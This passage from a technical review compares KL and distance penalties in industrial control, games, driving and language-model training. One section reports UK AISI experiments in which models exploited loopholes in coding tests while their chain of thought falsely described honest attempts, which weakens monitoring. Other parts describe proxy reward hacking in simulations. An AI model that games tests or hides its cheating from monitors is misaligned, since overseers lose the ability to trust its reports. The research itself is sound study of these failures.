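and later steps count for slightly less. At λ = 0 the policy only imitates, and at λ = 1 it optimizes freely. In between, the penalty weight per unit of reward is (1 − λ)/λ, which is 4 at λ = 0.2, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 0.25 at λ = 0.8. The researchers scaled the rewards to about the same size as the penalties so that neither would swamp the other.

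Taking the lowest of four predictions is pessimistic, because an action scores well only if all four models predict it will do well. When the researchers used the average prediction or a single model instead, performance at high λ fell off faster on the datasets from better policies.

At λ = 0 the policy is meant to imitate the original behavior, but it did not do so accurately when the researchers drew λ evenly from the whole range, so they drew most values from near the two ends. They also added a penalty at λ = 0 for differing from the logged actions. Without it, the policy could match the clone in simulated states that never occurred in the data and still differ from what the original policy did.

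Swazinna and colleagues suggest that the user start at λ = 0, check that the policy behaves like the old one, and then raise λ in small steps. If performance drops or the user becomes uncomfortable with the behavior, they can lower λ immediately without retraining. Software could also choose λ, but the researchers deliberately left the choice to a person.

LION was tested on the industrial benchmark, a simulator that reproduces common difficulties of industrial control, such as delayed effects and hidden variables, without copying any particular plant. The controller adjusts three settings and observes only 6 of 20 state variables. It is rewarded for keeping both fatigue and consumption low, but one usually rises as the other falls. The 16 datasets were generated by three computer policies (one good, one mediocre and one deliberately bad) mixed with different amounts of random action. None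 of the data came from human operators.

At its best λ setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of the 16 datasets and came close on the other three. This comparison somewhat favors LION, because its best setting was chosen after seeing the true performance, while the competing methods ran at their standard settings. In a more realistic test, a hypothetical cautious user raises λ in steps of 0.05 and stops when performance drops. The table compares the results with those of MOPO, which penalizes uncertain predictions, when the user loosens its penalty in the same way. Returns closer to zero are better.

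| Source of the data | Final λ | LION's return | MOPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad policy, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre policy, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Good policy, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The best distance from the reference depends on the data. The user had no reason to stay close to the bad policy, and the random actions gave the models' training data a wide range of behavior. The records from the mediocre policy covered only a narrow range, and moving further from that policy soon stopped helping.

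The distance from the original policy rose steadily as λ increased, but engineers cannot assume that it always will. When Swazinna and colleagues used MOPO to train separate policies at slightly different penalty strengths, the policies often behaved very differently. Slightly weakening the penalty may therefore produce a much stranger controller, even if the previous one behaved well.

LION also depends on simulating 100 steps with reasonable accuracy. When the researchers used a value estimate instead, the policy behaved the same way at every dial setting. They warn that cloning may be difficult if different people ran the plant at different times, which is likely in any plant that works in shifts.

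### Filtering a learned simulator in coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that four coal-fired power stations in China have used to burn coal more efficiently. Running one unit involves 70 to 100 major control variables, including settings for the valves that feed air to the burner. The researchers trained the system on only one or two years of records because equipment wears and changes, and older data may no longer describe the plant.

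DeepThermal first learns a simulator from the records and then trains its policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Two filters determine how much the training relies on each simulated step. One of them, the sensitivity filter, adds a little random noise to the simulator's input several times and discards the step if the prediction changes too much.

The density filter estimates how common the combination of state and action is in the records. If it is common enough, the simulated reward stays as it is. Otherwise the system divides the reward by

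1 + κ · (density threshold − estimated density)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. If κ is 5 and the density score is 0.2 below the threshold, the reward is halved. The researchers penalize rare combinations instead of discarding them because a simulator can still predict well where data are scarce, provided the pattern is simple. On standard robot-simulation benchmarks, looser filters worked better when the learned simulator was reliable and tighter ones worked better when it was not.

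Neither filter checks whether a familiar state is dangerous. DeepThermal uses a cost critic for this, a second value estimate that predicts future violations of limits on quantities such as internal pressure and temperature. During training, the system penalizes predicted violations, increasing the penalty weight while they exceed an allowed level and reducing it when they fall below that level. This controls violations only on average, but Bloor and colleagues note that process plants typically need limits to hold at every time step.

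In these trials, DeepThermal displayed recommended settings and human operators made the changes. The display used red where the current setting was far from the recommendation and yellow where it was moderately far. Zhan and colleagues report detailed results from two of the four stations, in tests that lasted between one and about two hours. The largest increase in combustion efficiency within roughly an hour ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points across the tests. That gain is valuable if it lasts, since the researchers estimate that half a percent would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

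These were before-and-after tests, so something else might have changed during the same hour. The researchers also report that all four plants operated safely. Since an operator carried out every recommendation, the operators' judgment may have contributed as much to this as the filters did.

### When the restraint is too strict

The DeepThermal paper calls methods that hold a policy close to recorded data "overconservative" and says they make it hard to outperform a mediocre operator. Zhan and colleagues repeat the criticism in their data-center paper, arguing that strict constraints leave a policy unable to cope with situations outside the data, which is a serious problem when the records cover a narrow range of behavior. For example, if the old controller almost never changed a fan's speed, nearly every improvement will fall outside the data.

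Their data-center controller keeps a squared-distance penalty but adds a second test based on physics. Basic physical laws look the same if time runs backward. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the room's state changes going forward in time and another to predict the change going backward. The two predictions should be equal and opposite. The policy maximizes

scaled value estimate − (policy's action − logged action)² − disagreement between the two models

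The third term gives the policy some guidance where the logs give little. But it only checks whether two learned models agree, and they could agree and both be wrong.

The data center's operator let the system take over gradually, first controlling 4 of the air-cooling units in each room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs, which prevented sudden jumps. The savings of 14 to 21 percent described earlier are reductions in cooling energy as a share of server energy. This share fell from about 4.4 to 3.4 percent in one room and from about 6.0 to 4.9 percent in the other. The cold aisles stayed below their limit of 25 degrees Celsius throughout.

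The savings came mostly from running the fans more slowly while opening the cold-water valves slightly wider. The old controllers had left several fans at nearly the same speed for long periods, but the new one adjusted them throughout the day. So the new controller behaved visibly differently, even with a penalty on distance from logged actions.

The researchers were not allowed to try potentially unsafe methods in the data center, so they compared methods on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter temperature limit of 22 degrees. Zhan and colleagues report that their controller was the most efficient at every load and never exceeded the limit. An earlier reinforcement-learning method for cooling also saved energy but let the temperature exceed the limit. So did conservative Q-learning, whose pessimism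 about unfamiliar actions was evidently not enough to prevent this.

Removing the time-reversal term reduced the savings, which supports the claim that penalizing distance from the data is not the only useful restraint. But the researchers did not report a version without the distance penalty, so its contribution remains unclear. Six-hour runs on one cooling unit also provide little evidence about rare failures.

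A simulated chemical plant gives some further support to the complaint about strictness. The reactor in the HOFLON study makes a polymer and releases heat as it does so, which speeds up the reaction and can make it run away. At every step, the HOFLON controller searches for the action with the highest value of

estimated value − w₁ · (reconstruction error) − w₂ · (change from the last action)²

where w₁ and w₂ are penalty weights. Over 100 simulated start-ups, it earned an average total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the conventional controllers that produced the data. Durkin and colleagues think implicit Q-learning lost out by sticking so closely to recorded actions that it gave up slightly unfamiliar but better combinations. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the cost of closeness alone. The researchers also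 acknowledge that their penalty reduces the risk of exploiting errors in the value estimate without eliminating it.

Staying close to the data can also leave faults in place. Durkin and colleagues trained policies on a similar reactor by behavior cloning and implicit Q-learning, and found that offline policies could settle slightly off target and perform worse near it. To correct this while the controller runs, they added a separate network that predicts how far the reactor will be from its targets after a given action. The controller then adjusts its proposed action slightly to reduce that predicted distance.

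The researchers built the network so that its prediction is always bowl-shaped as the action varies, so moving downhill leads toward a single lowest point. This made the network less accurate. In one scenario it explained 73 percent of the variation in the test data, while an ordinary network explained 99 percent. Even so, the corrected controllers could outperform conventional ones and remained stable during start-ups and product changes. The correction pulls the controller toward its targets rather than back toward the operators' behavior, so it may make the controller safer but less like the operators.

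All of these studies measured performance, and most also checked whether the plant stayed within its limits. Chan and colleagues' reactor start-ups showed that neither measure tests predictability.

LION's distance curves and DeepThermal's colored warnings come closer, but they compare individual actions and don't test what people expect. Durkin and colleagues propose running HOFLON in the background of a real plant and logging how far its suggestions differ from the existing control system's actions. This logging would not replace tests with people, and they say that deciding when a suggestion is too far off remains an open research problem.

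### Plants and language models compared

The two fields use similar penalties under quite different conditions.

| | Language models | Plant controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A frozen earlier model | Logged actions of operators or older controllers, or a clone of them |
| Reference probabilities | Known: developers can compute them for any text | Estimated from records, or replaced by a distance |
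| Error the penalty guards against | A reward model that scores bad responses too highly | A value estimate or simulator that overrates actions and states missing from the records |
| Hard limits behind the penalty | Usually none during training, though filters or reviewers may block finished text | Equipment limits, safety constraints, and operators or conventional controllers that can take over |

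A plant engineer must estimate the reference probabilities from a finite set of records, so an error in the clone or the density estimate can make an unfamiliar action look normal.

Errors also build up differently in plant control and language models. In the summarization work described earlier, the reward model scored each finished summary once, so its error entered the reward once. A plant's value estimate is often trained on its own predictions, so errors can accumulate over many steps. Plant engineers tend to have a better measure of success than language model developers, but they have more difficulty predicting it.

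The hard limits matter most in judging how far the plant results apply to language models. A valve can't open beyond 100 percent, and Google's cooling system considered only actions that met its safety constraints, so the penalty is one of several restraints in a plant. A language model in training can produce any sequence of tokens, so its developers rely much more on the penalty.

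## Whether closeness makes behavior predictable to people

Calling a controller predictable can mean that the reference model gives its actions high probability, that a person watching it can anticipate its next action, or that a person can understand why it took an action. KL divergence measures only the first of these, and only as an average. Only tests with people can show whether they anticipate or understand the actions, and the tests that come closest to doing this involve games.

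### What an average can hide

There is a good argument for treating KL divergence as a measure of predictability. Define the surprise of an action as the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave it. An action the observer was sure of has zero surprise, and an action the observer gave a 1 percent chance has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Now imagine an observer who knows exactly how often operators take each action in each situation, and who expects the controller to do the same. For this observer,

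average surprise = surprise left if the observer knew the controller's own probabilities + KL(π ‖ ρ)

So the divergence is the extra surprise from treating the controller as if it were an operator. If the divergence is small, treating the controller this way makes this observer's predictions only slightly worse on average.

No real operator knows all those probabilities, though, and a small average can hide a change that everyone in the control room would notice. Suppose a controller makes one decision a minute. During steady running, operators open a certain bypass valve once in 10,000 decisions, or about once a week. The trained controller opens it once in 100 decisions, or about 14 times a day. The divergence per decision is

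0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats

although the total keeps growing over a shift. That is about a fourteenth of the divergence in the fan example. An operator who always predicted that the valve would stay shut would still be right 99 percent of the time. Yet the staff would see as many openings in a day as they used to see in three months. Anyone who trusted the controller because it stayed close to a known solution, as Swazinna and colleagues suggest, would have a strange first day.

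Operators might get used to the openings if they could tell when each one was coming. Suppose the controller opens the valve whenever a feed temperature crosses some level, which happens in one decision out of 100, and never at any other time. Operators' own openings have nothing to do with that temperature. A person who learned the rule could predict every opening, but each one contributes ln(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats, so the divergence averages about 0.092 nats per decision. A controller that opens the valve equally often but at random has less than half that divergence, so a KL penalty favors it even though nobody could anticipate its openings.

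A perfect copy of the operators can also be hard to predict. If two shifts handle the same situation in opposite ways, a policy cloned perfectly from their combined records has zero divergence from them but acts like one shift or the other at random.

### Playing better while still playing like people

Researchers have used board games to test whether an optimizer can outperform a model of human behavior and still resemble people. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with neural networks that imitate human players. For chess and Go, they added a search that looks ahead and favors moves that lead to good positions, with a bonus for moves that are likely under the imitation network. An earlier analysis had shown that this common form of search approximately maximizes estimated value with a KL penalty for departing from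 that network's predictions.

A single setting controls how strongly the search is pulled toward human play. The researchers varied it and counted how often the program's top choice matched the human player's move in a recorded game.

| Pull toward the human model | Chess, players rated about 1100 | Chess, players rated about 1900 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone, no search | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
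| Strong (setting of 10) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Moderate (setting of 2) | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Weak (setting of 0.5) | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the program play more like strong human players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, so a program that also plans models them better. With some settings, the program won more than 90 percent of games against the human model and matched human moves more often than that model did. When the pull toward the human model was too weak, the program matched human moves less often than it did without search.

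They found a similar pattern in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and all move at once. They used the version without conversation, in which players can cooperate only through their moves. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the program matched human orders about as often as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as high. With a weight of 0.001, it scored higher and resembled human play more closely than search without a penalty did. Two earlier reinforcement-learning programs matched human orders only 29 and 38 percent of the time.

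These percentages measure how well a program predicts people, but an operator needs to know how well people can predict the program. They still allow a rough estimate. A player who assumed that the program would choose the player's own move would be right about as often as the two moves match, which is 54 percent of the time in the best chess case. A player who studied the program's habits might do better. The search explains little of the mismatch, since the pure imitation model disagreed with the recorded players almost as often. Chess players differ a great deal from one another, and plant operators may too.

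### Games with live partners

The card game Hanabi is closer to a test of anticipation. In the two-player version, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the two can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about color or number. They share a score of up to 25 points. A good hint relies on the partner understanding why it was given, so teammates who misread each other tend to score badly.

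Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a Hanabi program from about 240,000 games that people played online. They penalized departures from human play when building a better model of human players, training a partner for that model, and searching ahead during the game. They compared the program with one trained without this penalty to be the best possible partner for a plain imitation of human players. Each of 56 testers played one game with each program and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which.

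| Testers | With a human expert | With the unpenalized program | With the penalized program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both programs played better with the group as a whole than the human experts did, but the difference between the two programs is well within the margin of error. The clearest result is that experts played well with other experts. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them more predictable to each other. If so, the experts benefited from a convention that both players knew, and a penalty toward the average online player does not supply one.

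The researchers then had experts play repeatedly with both programs, 224 games in total. The penalized program averaged 22.2 points and reached the perfect score in 32 percent of its games, compared with 21.2 points and 23 percent for the unpenalized one. Neither difference quite meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.097 for the averages and 0.058 for the perfect scores). The team did not have the resources to test the three uses of the penalty separately, so even a real improvement might have come from the search or the better human model.

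The gap was larger in Diplomacy, though the comparison was weaker. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which one program played six people in every game. Two versions of the penalized program, Diplodocus, averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points, where an equal share would be about 14 percent. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A program trained by self-play (against copies of itself) without human data averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd. A third kind of program, trained to beat an imitation of human players, averaged 23 percent, but 50 games each are too few to distinguish it from Diplodocus.

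Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. They may have been judging its strength, since all three also picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program. Success in Diplomacy is also poor evidence of predictability, because everyone moves at once and a player is at a disadvantage if rivals can guess their next move.

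In the Diplomacy work, starting from familiar behavior was not enough to keep a program playing like people. One comparison program began as an imitation of human players and then trained without a penalty. It drifted away from human moves as training went on, while the more strongly penalized version of Diplodocus kept matching them.

A later experiment involved far more people. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a chess program called Allie on 91 million online games. Allie predicts which move a person would make in each position and how long they would think about it, and it searches longer where a person would think longer. Four versions of Allie and an older imitation program played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The version with this adjustable search came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average, a gap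 at which the stronger player would be expected to score about 57 percent of the points. However, evenly matched players can still find each other's moves hard to understand.

### Sharing a road

Driving is more like plant control than chess is, because a mistake can injure someone and other people must act on what they expect the machine to do. Researchers often train simulated drivers by self-play, with every car following the same policy. These cars can learn habits that work with each other but fail with people. For example, a reward that covers only reaching a destination favors neither side of the road.

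Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, penalized a driving policy for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. They tested one trained car at a time among cars that replayed recorded human trips. On the training scenes, the collision rate of the unpenalized policy rose from 4 percent among its own copies to 24 percent among the recorded cars, while that of the penalized policy rose from 3 to 10 percent. On 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic, the rates were 27 percent without the penalty and 15 percent with it. When the researchers reviewed the penalized policy's failures, about 35 percent were collisions in which it had failed to anticipate a recorded driver.

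The most recent test, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), used far more simulated practice, training policies on about 63 years of driving. Among recorded drivers, the policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes. A penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7 percent, and using three hours of data cut it to 0.6 percent. The penalized cars kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. Their trips took an average of 64 time steps, compared with 38 for the unpenalized cars. But they also left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenes instead of 0.6 percent, and they caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the 200 hardest scenes.

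In this case, the model that resembled people more got along with them less well. A pure imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.725 for the penalized policy, but it caused more than twice as many collisions.

Both of these driving studies reverse the usual divergence. They average over what the human model would do, not over what the trained policy does:

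KL(ρ ‖ π) = Σ ρ(a) · ln( ρ(a) / π(a) )

The reversed divergence mainly penalizes a policy for neglecting things that people often do, and it penalizes new behavior only lightly. Suppose a policy makes a maneuver that people never make in 10 percent of its decisions and copies people exactly in the rest. Its reversed divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, while its divergence in the usual direction is infinite. Jacob and colleagues used both directions in their games and did not find the choice critical. For someone worried about being surprised, though, the usual direction is more relevant because it penalizes unfamiliar actions directly.

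Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, do use the usual direction, with a large model of human driving as the reference. They write that driving policies must be predictable, but they evaluate theirs by how closely it matches recorded driving. Its realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone. In all three driving studies, the other road users were recordings, simple rule-following programs or copies of the trained policy. Recordings can't react to a nearby car's unexpected behavior, and none of the studies tested whether live drivers could predict what the policies would do. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest testing their policies alongside people who drive in virtual reality.

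None of the game, driving or plant studies described here asked plant operators to predict a regularized controller's next move, though someone may have run such a test elsewhere. It would not be hard to design. Researchers could replay a controller's shift, pause it at several points, and ask operators what comes next and why. They could repeat this at several penalty strengths, and also ask operators to predict their own colleagues' moves, to learn how much of the error is due to the controller. Many of the pauses would have to come just before unusual moves. Otherwise, an operator who always predicted a closed bypass valve would score 99 percent without learning anything useful about the controller.

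### When reasoning stays familiar and stops being true

Unlike a valve controller, a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. Developers use this text, called the chain of thought, to monitor models for bad behavior. If the text is accurate, a reader can anticipate what the model will do and understand why. Experiments at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that a KL penalty can make the text less accurate.

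Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems that the models could solve honestly no more than about 2 percent of the time. The automatic tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program quit early with a code that signals success. The prompt described the loopholes, told the model not to use them, and told it that its reasoning had to match its output. Passing the tests earned 4 points, whether or not the model used a loophole, and writing the reasoning in the right format earned 1.

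Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of Olmo-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, one with no KL penalty and one with a penalty weight of 0.02. Both learned to exploit the tests. The model's reasoning generally mentioned the exploit in the run without the penalty, but in the run with it, the reasoning often described an honest attempt to solve the problem while the code used a loophole. Two runs of a smaller Olmo model exploited the tests at similar rates and showed the same difference in reasoning. The researchers did not claim that the penalty caused the difference, because they had done only these two experiments and had not repeated them with other random seeds.

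In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up with more runs, *Preliminary investigation*. Olmo-32B's reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty than without it across three random seeds. Reasoning counts as unfaithful if another language model reads it alongside the code and judges that the two disagree about whether to exploit the tests. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which was run with one seed, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and almost all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

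The proposed explanation is that the reward and the penalty act on different parts of the response. The reward depends on the code, so training shifts the code toward the loopholes. These loopholes are simple enough for the model to use without first writing about them, so reasoning about them does not increase the reward. The penalty applies to every token and pulls the reasoning back toward what the original model would have written, which is an earnest attempt at the problem. The penalty made up only about 2 to 3 percent of the training loss, but the reward did not push the reasoning the other way.

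Two changes to the training support this account. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code and left the reasoning free, unfaithfulness fell by about half. When they kept the full penalty but took away half a point for unfaithful reasoning, nearly all the reasoning became faithful, but the model still exploited the tests and its reasoning moved further from the original model's. The researchers are unsure whether rewarding faithfulness is wise, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

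This explanation may be incomplete, because the best penalized policy keeps the reference model's odds among responses with equal rewards. Suppose that before training, a model used a loophole openly in one response out of 1,000 and without mentioning it in one out of 10,000. Since both kinds of response pass the tests, the best penalized policy would still produce ten open exploits for every unmentioned one. For unmentioned exploits to dominate, they must have been more common before training, or training must have missed the best policy. The second is plausible because the institute added the penalty to the training loss token by token, which may penalize a reasoning token for being unusual but not for making the later code more unusual.

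The penalty is also not the only cause. Besides the Qwen result, Olmo-32B exploited tests without mentioning it in some of the March runs that apparently had no penalty, after training on documents that described the loopholes. Memorization could explain some of this, because the same three loopholes worked on every problem, so the model had little need to reason about each one.

Models whose reasoning faithfully described how they exploited the tests misbehaved on separate misalignment tests about three times as often as models whose reasoning left the exploit out. UK AISI suggests that a model may learn more deeply from cheating when it reasons about it explicitly. A developer might therefore have to choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that has learned less bad behavior from the same flawed tests.

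UK AISI describes the work as preliminary and is uncertain how much it matters for the largest models. Companies do not usually disclose whether they train with KL penalties, and they may remove such obvious loopholes before training. However, when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other commercial models tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploit without writing any reasoning. Developers often include a KL penalty partly to keep a model's text readable, but in the training runs the text became misleading while remaining readable. The institute argues that companies that say they do not train on their models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty on the reasoning tokens.

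## Why similar actions can lead to unfamiliar states

Most of the penalties described so far compare a controller's action with what operators would do in the same situation. They don't assess whether the situation itself is familiar. A controller can therefore act much as operators would at every step and still, over several hours, bring the plant into a condition that operators have never had to manage.

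### A tank that slowly fills

Suppose a controller sets the inlet valve of a tank once a minute. Operators' settings vary around a usual position with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, independently from one minute to the next. The controller's settings vary by the same amount, but around a position 0.5 points further open. By the Gaussian formula given earlier, the divergence is 0.5²/(2 · 2²), or 0.031 nats a minute. This difference is too small to notice by watching individual valve moves.

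Each extra point of opening raises the level by 0.1 percent of the tank's height a minute, and nothing corrects the level. The bias therefore adds 0.05 percent a minute. After eight hours, the level is on average too high by 24 percent of the tank's height, and the total divergence is 15 nats.

An optimizer could have a strong incentive to do this. If the proxy reward gives 0.01 a minute for each percent of extra level, perhaps because a fuller tank saves pumping power, the bias adds about 58 to the reward over the shift. At a penalty weight of 1, it adds only 15 to the penalty. The penalty grows in proportion to time, but the added reward grows with the square of time because the level keeps rising.

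Now suppose operators correct the level by closing the valve 0.1 points for each percent that the tank is too full. The controller copies this correction but keeps its bias of 0.5 points. The level rises until the tank is 5 percent too full, where the correction cancels the bias, and then stays there.

| What the controller does | Do operators correct the level? | Divergence over eight hours | Average level at the end |
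|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the valve 0.5 points too far | No | 15 nats | 24% too high |
| Always opens the valve 0.5 points too far | Yes | 15 nats | 5% too high |
| Alternates between 0.5 points too far open and 0.5 points too far closed | No | 15 nats | Normal |

All three controllers incur the same penalty, although one is about to cause a spill and another has no effect on the level.

A cap on the total divergence gives some protection, because the KL divergence between the states that two policies reach at a given moment can't exceed the total divergence of the actions that led there. In the uncorrected tank, a cap of 1 nat per shift would limit the drift to about 6 percent. But it would also rule out the harmless alternating controller, because it limits every departure from the operators' actions, whether or not they accumulate.

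The greatest risk comes from slow variables that operators do not correct, such as deposits in a heat exchanger or the remaining stock of an additive. A controller that stays close to the operators' behavior also copies their corrections. But if a variable never moved under the old routine, operators never had to correct it, so the records contain no correction to copy. Even a copied correction may leave the plant in an unfamiliar state. If operators correct the tank as described, its level would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percent, so a level 5 percent too high would still be unusual.

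### What a correlated proxy can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on a policy's actions with penalties on its occupancy measure. The occupancy measure is how often the policy visits each state, or each combination of state and action, with later visits counting slightly less.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers choose a flawed proxy because it works well over the range of behavior they usually have in mind. They therefore call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is positive, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. A learned reward model meets this definition if its average squared error on the reference policy's behavior is small enough.

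In their traffic simulation, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive roughly as people do, so average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. But an optimizer controlling a few of the cars learned to stop one on a highway on-ramp. Highway traffic sped up because no cars were merging, while the cars behind the stopped one never arrived. The researchers count this as reward hacking because the true reward fell below what the reference policy achieves.

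They then prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy that visits only what the reference policy sometimes visits:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are measured from the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

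χ² = average of ( μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 )

Here μ is the trained policy's occupancy measure, μ_ref is the reference policy's, and the average is over what the trained policy visits. Chi-squared divergence penalizes visits that are rare under the reference policy far more than KL divergence does.

The proof rescales both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visits with divergence χ² can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come with a gain in true reward.

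Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8, or about −0.38, so the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.38 standard deviations.

The bound makes improvement harder to guarantee when the proxy is poor. At a given χ², the proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. The bound guarantees improvement only if a policy achieves more than 44 percent of that maximum when the correlation is 0.9, and more than 95 percent when it is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases, for every correlation, where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The bound is therefore more dependable for ruling out harm than for finding improvements.

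### Why action-level penalties lack this guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions offer no comparable guarantee. In their counterexample, a rare action becomes twice as frequent. It leads permanently from a state with a high true reward and a low proxy reward to one where the true reward is low and the proxy reward is high.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy takes the action that leads to the bad state 1 percent of the time and divides its time equally between the good and bad states. A policy that takes the action 2 percent of the time spends about two thirds of its time in the bad state, yet its divergence from the reference is only 0.004 nats for each step in the good state and zero everywhere else. If the action is ten times rarer under both policies and the horizon is ten times longer, the divergence per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the share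 of time spent in the bad state is nearly the same.

The result holds for KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and a wide family of others, for any correlation below 1, and however steeply the penalty grows with the divergence. But it shows only that for each such penalty, there is some environment where a policy can look better after the penalty and have a lower true reward. A particular plant may not be one. The theorem also concerns the average divergence per step, not the total, which in this example would not shrink as the horizon grew.

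### Traffic, insulin and chat

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a complicated system exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two measures. They ran the trained policy and the reference policy, collected the states and actions that each visited, and trained a discriminator, a network that guesses which policy a sample came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of μ/μ_ref. The researchers then reduced the reward for each sample by

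(λ / √χ²) · μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a)

where λ is the penalty weight and both the ratio and χ² are estimates from the discriminator. A state that the trained policy visits 100 times as often as the reference policy loses 100 times as much reward as one that they visit equally often. The researchers updated the policy with PPO and repeated the whole cycle.

The four simulated test environments were traffic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, lockdown rules in a pandemic, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The insulin proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, and the pandemic proxy leaves out political consequences. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

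A fifth test used RLHF on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | Action-level KL | Action-level chi-squared | State-action KL | State-action chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
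|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action-level | Same as action-level | Not tested |

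The glucose result most resembles the drifting tank. At each step, a policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy would. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 weights for the action-level KL penalty, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and none produced a policy better than the reference. The state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward.

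In traffic, the action-level KL penalty closed 70 percent of that gap and the state-action chi-squared penalty closed 84 percent. The difference may be smaller here because the exploit requires visibly unusual actions. A car has to stop on the ramp and stay there, which the reference drivers hardly ever do.

The table makes every method look easier to use than it is. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the original researchers chose the best setting by looking at the true reward, which a developer doesn't know. A poor choice can lead to much worse results. In the glucose task, a state-action chi-squared penalty five times as strong as the best one produced a median of −113.3, well below the reference policy. In traffic, halving the best weight left the median almost unchanged, but results varied so much between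 runs that at least one had evidently gone badly wrong.

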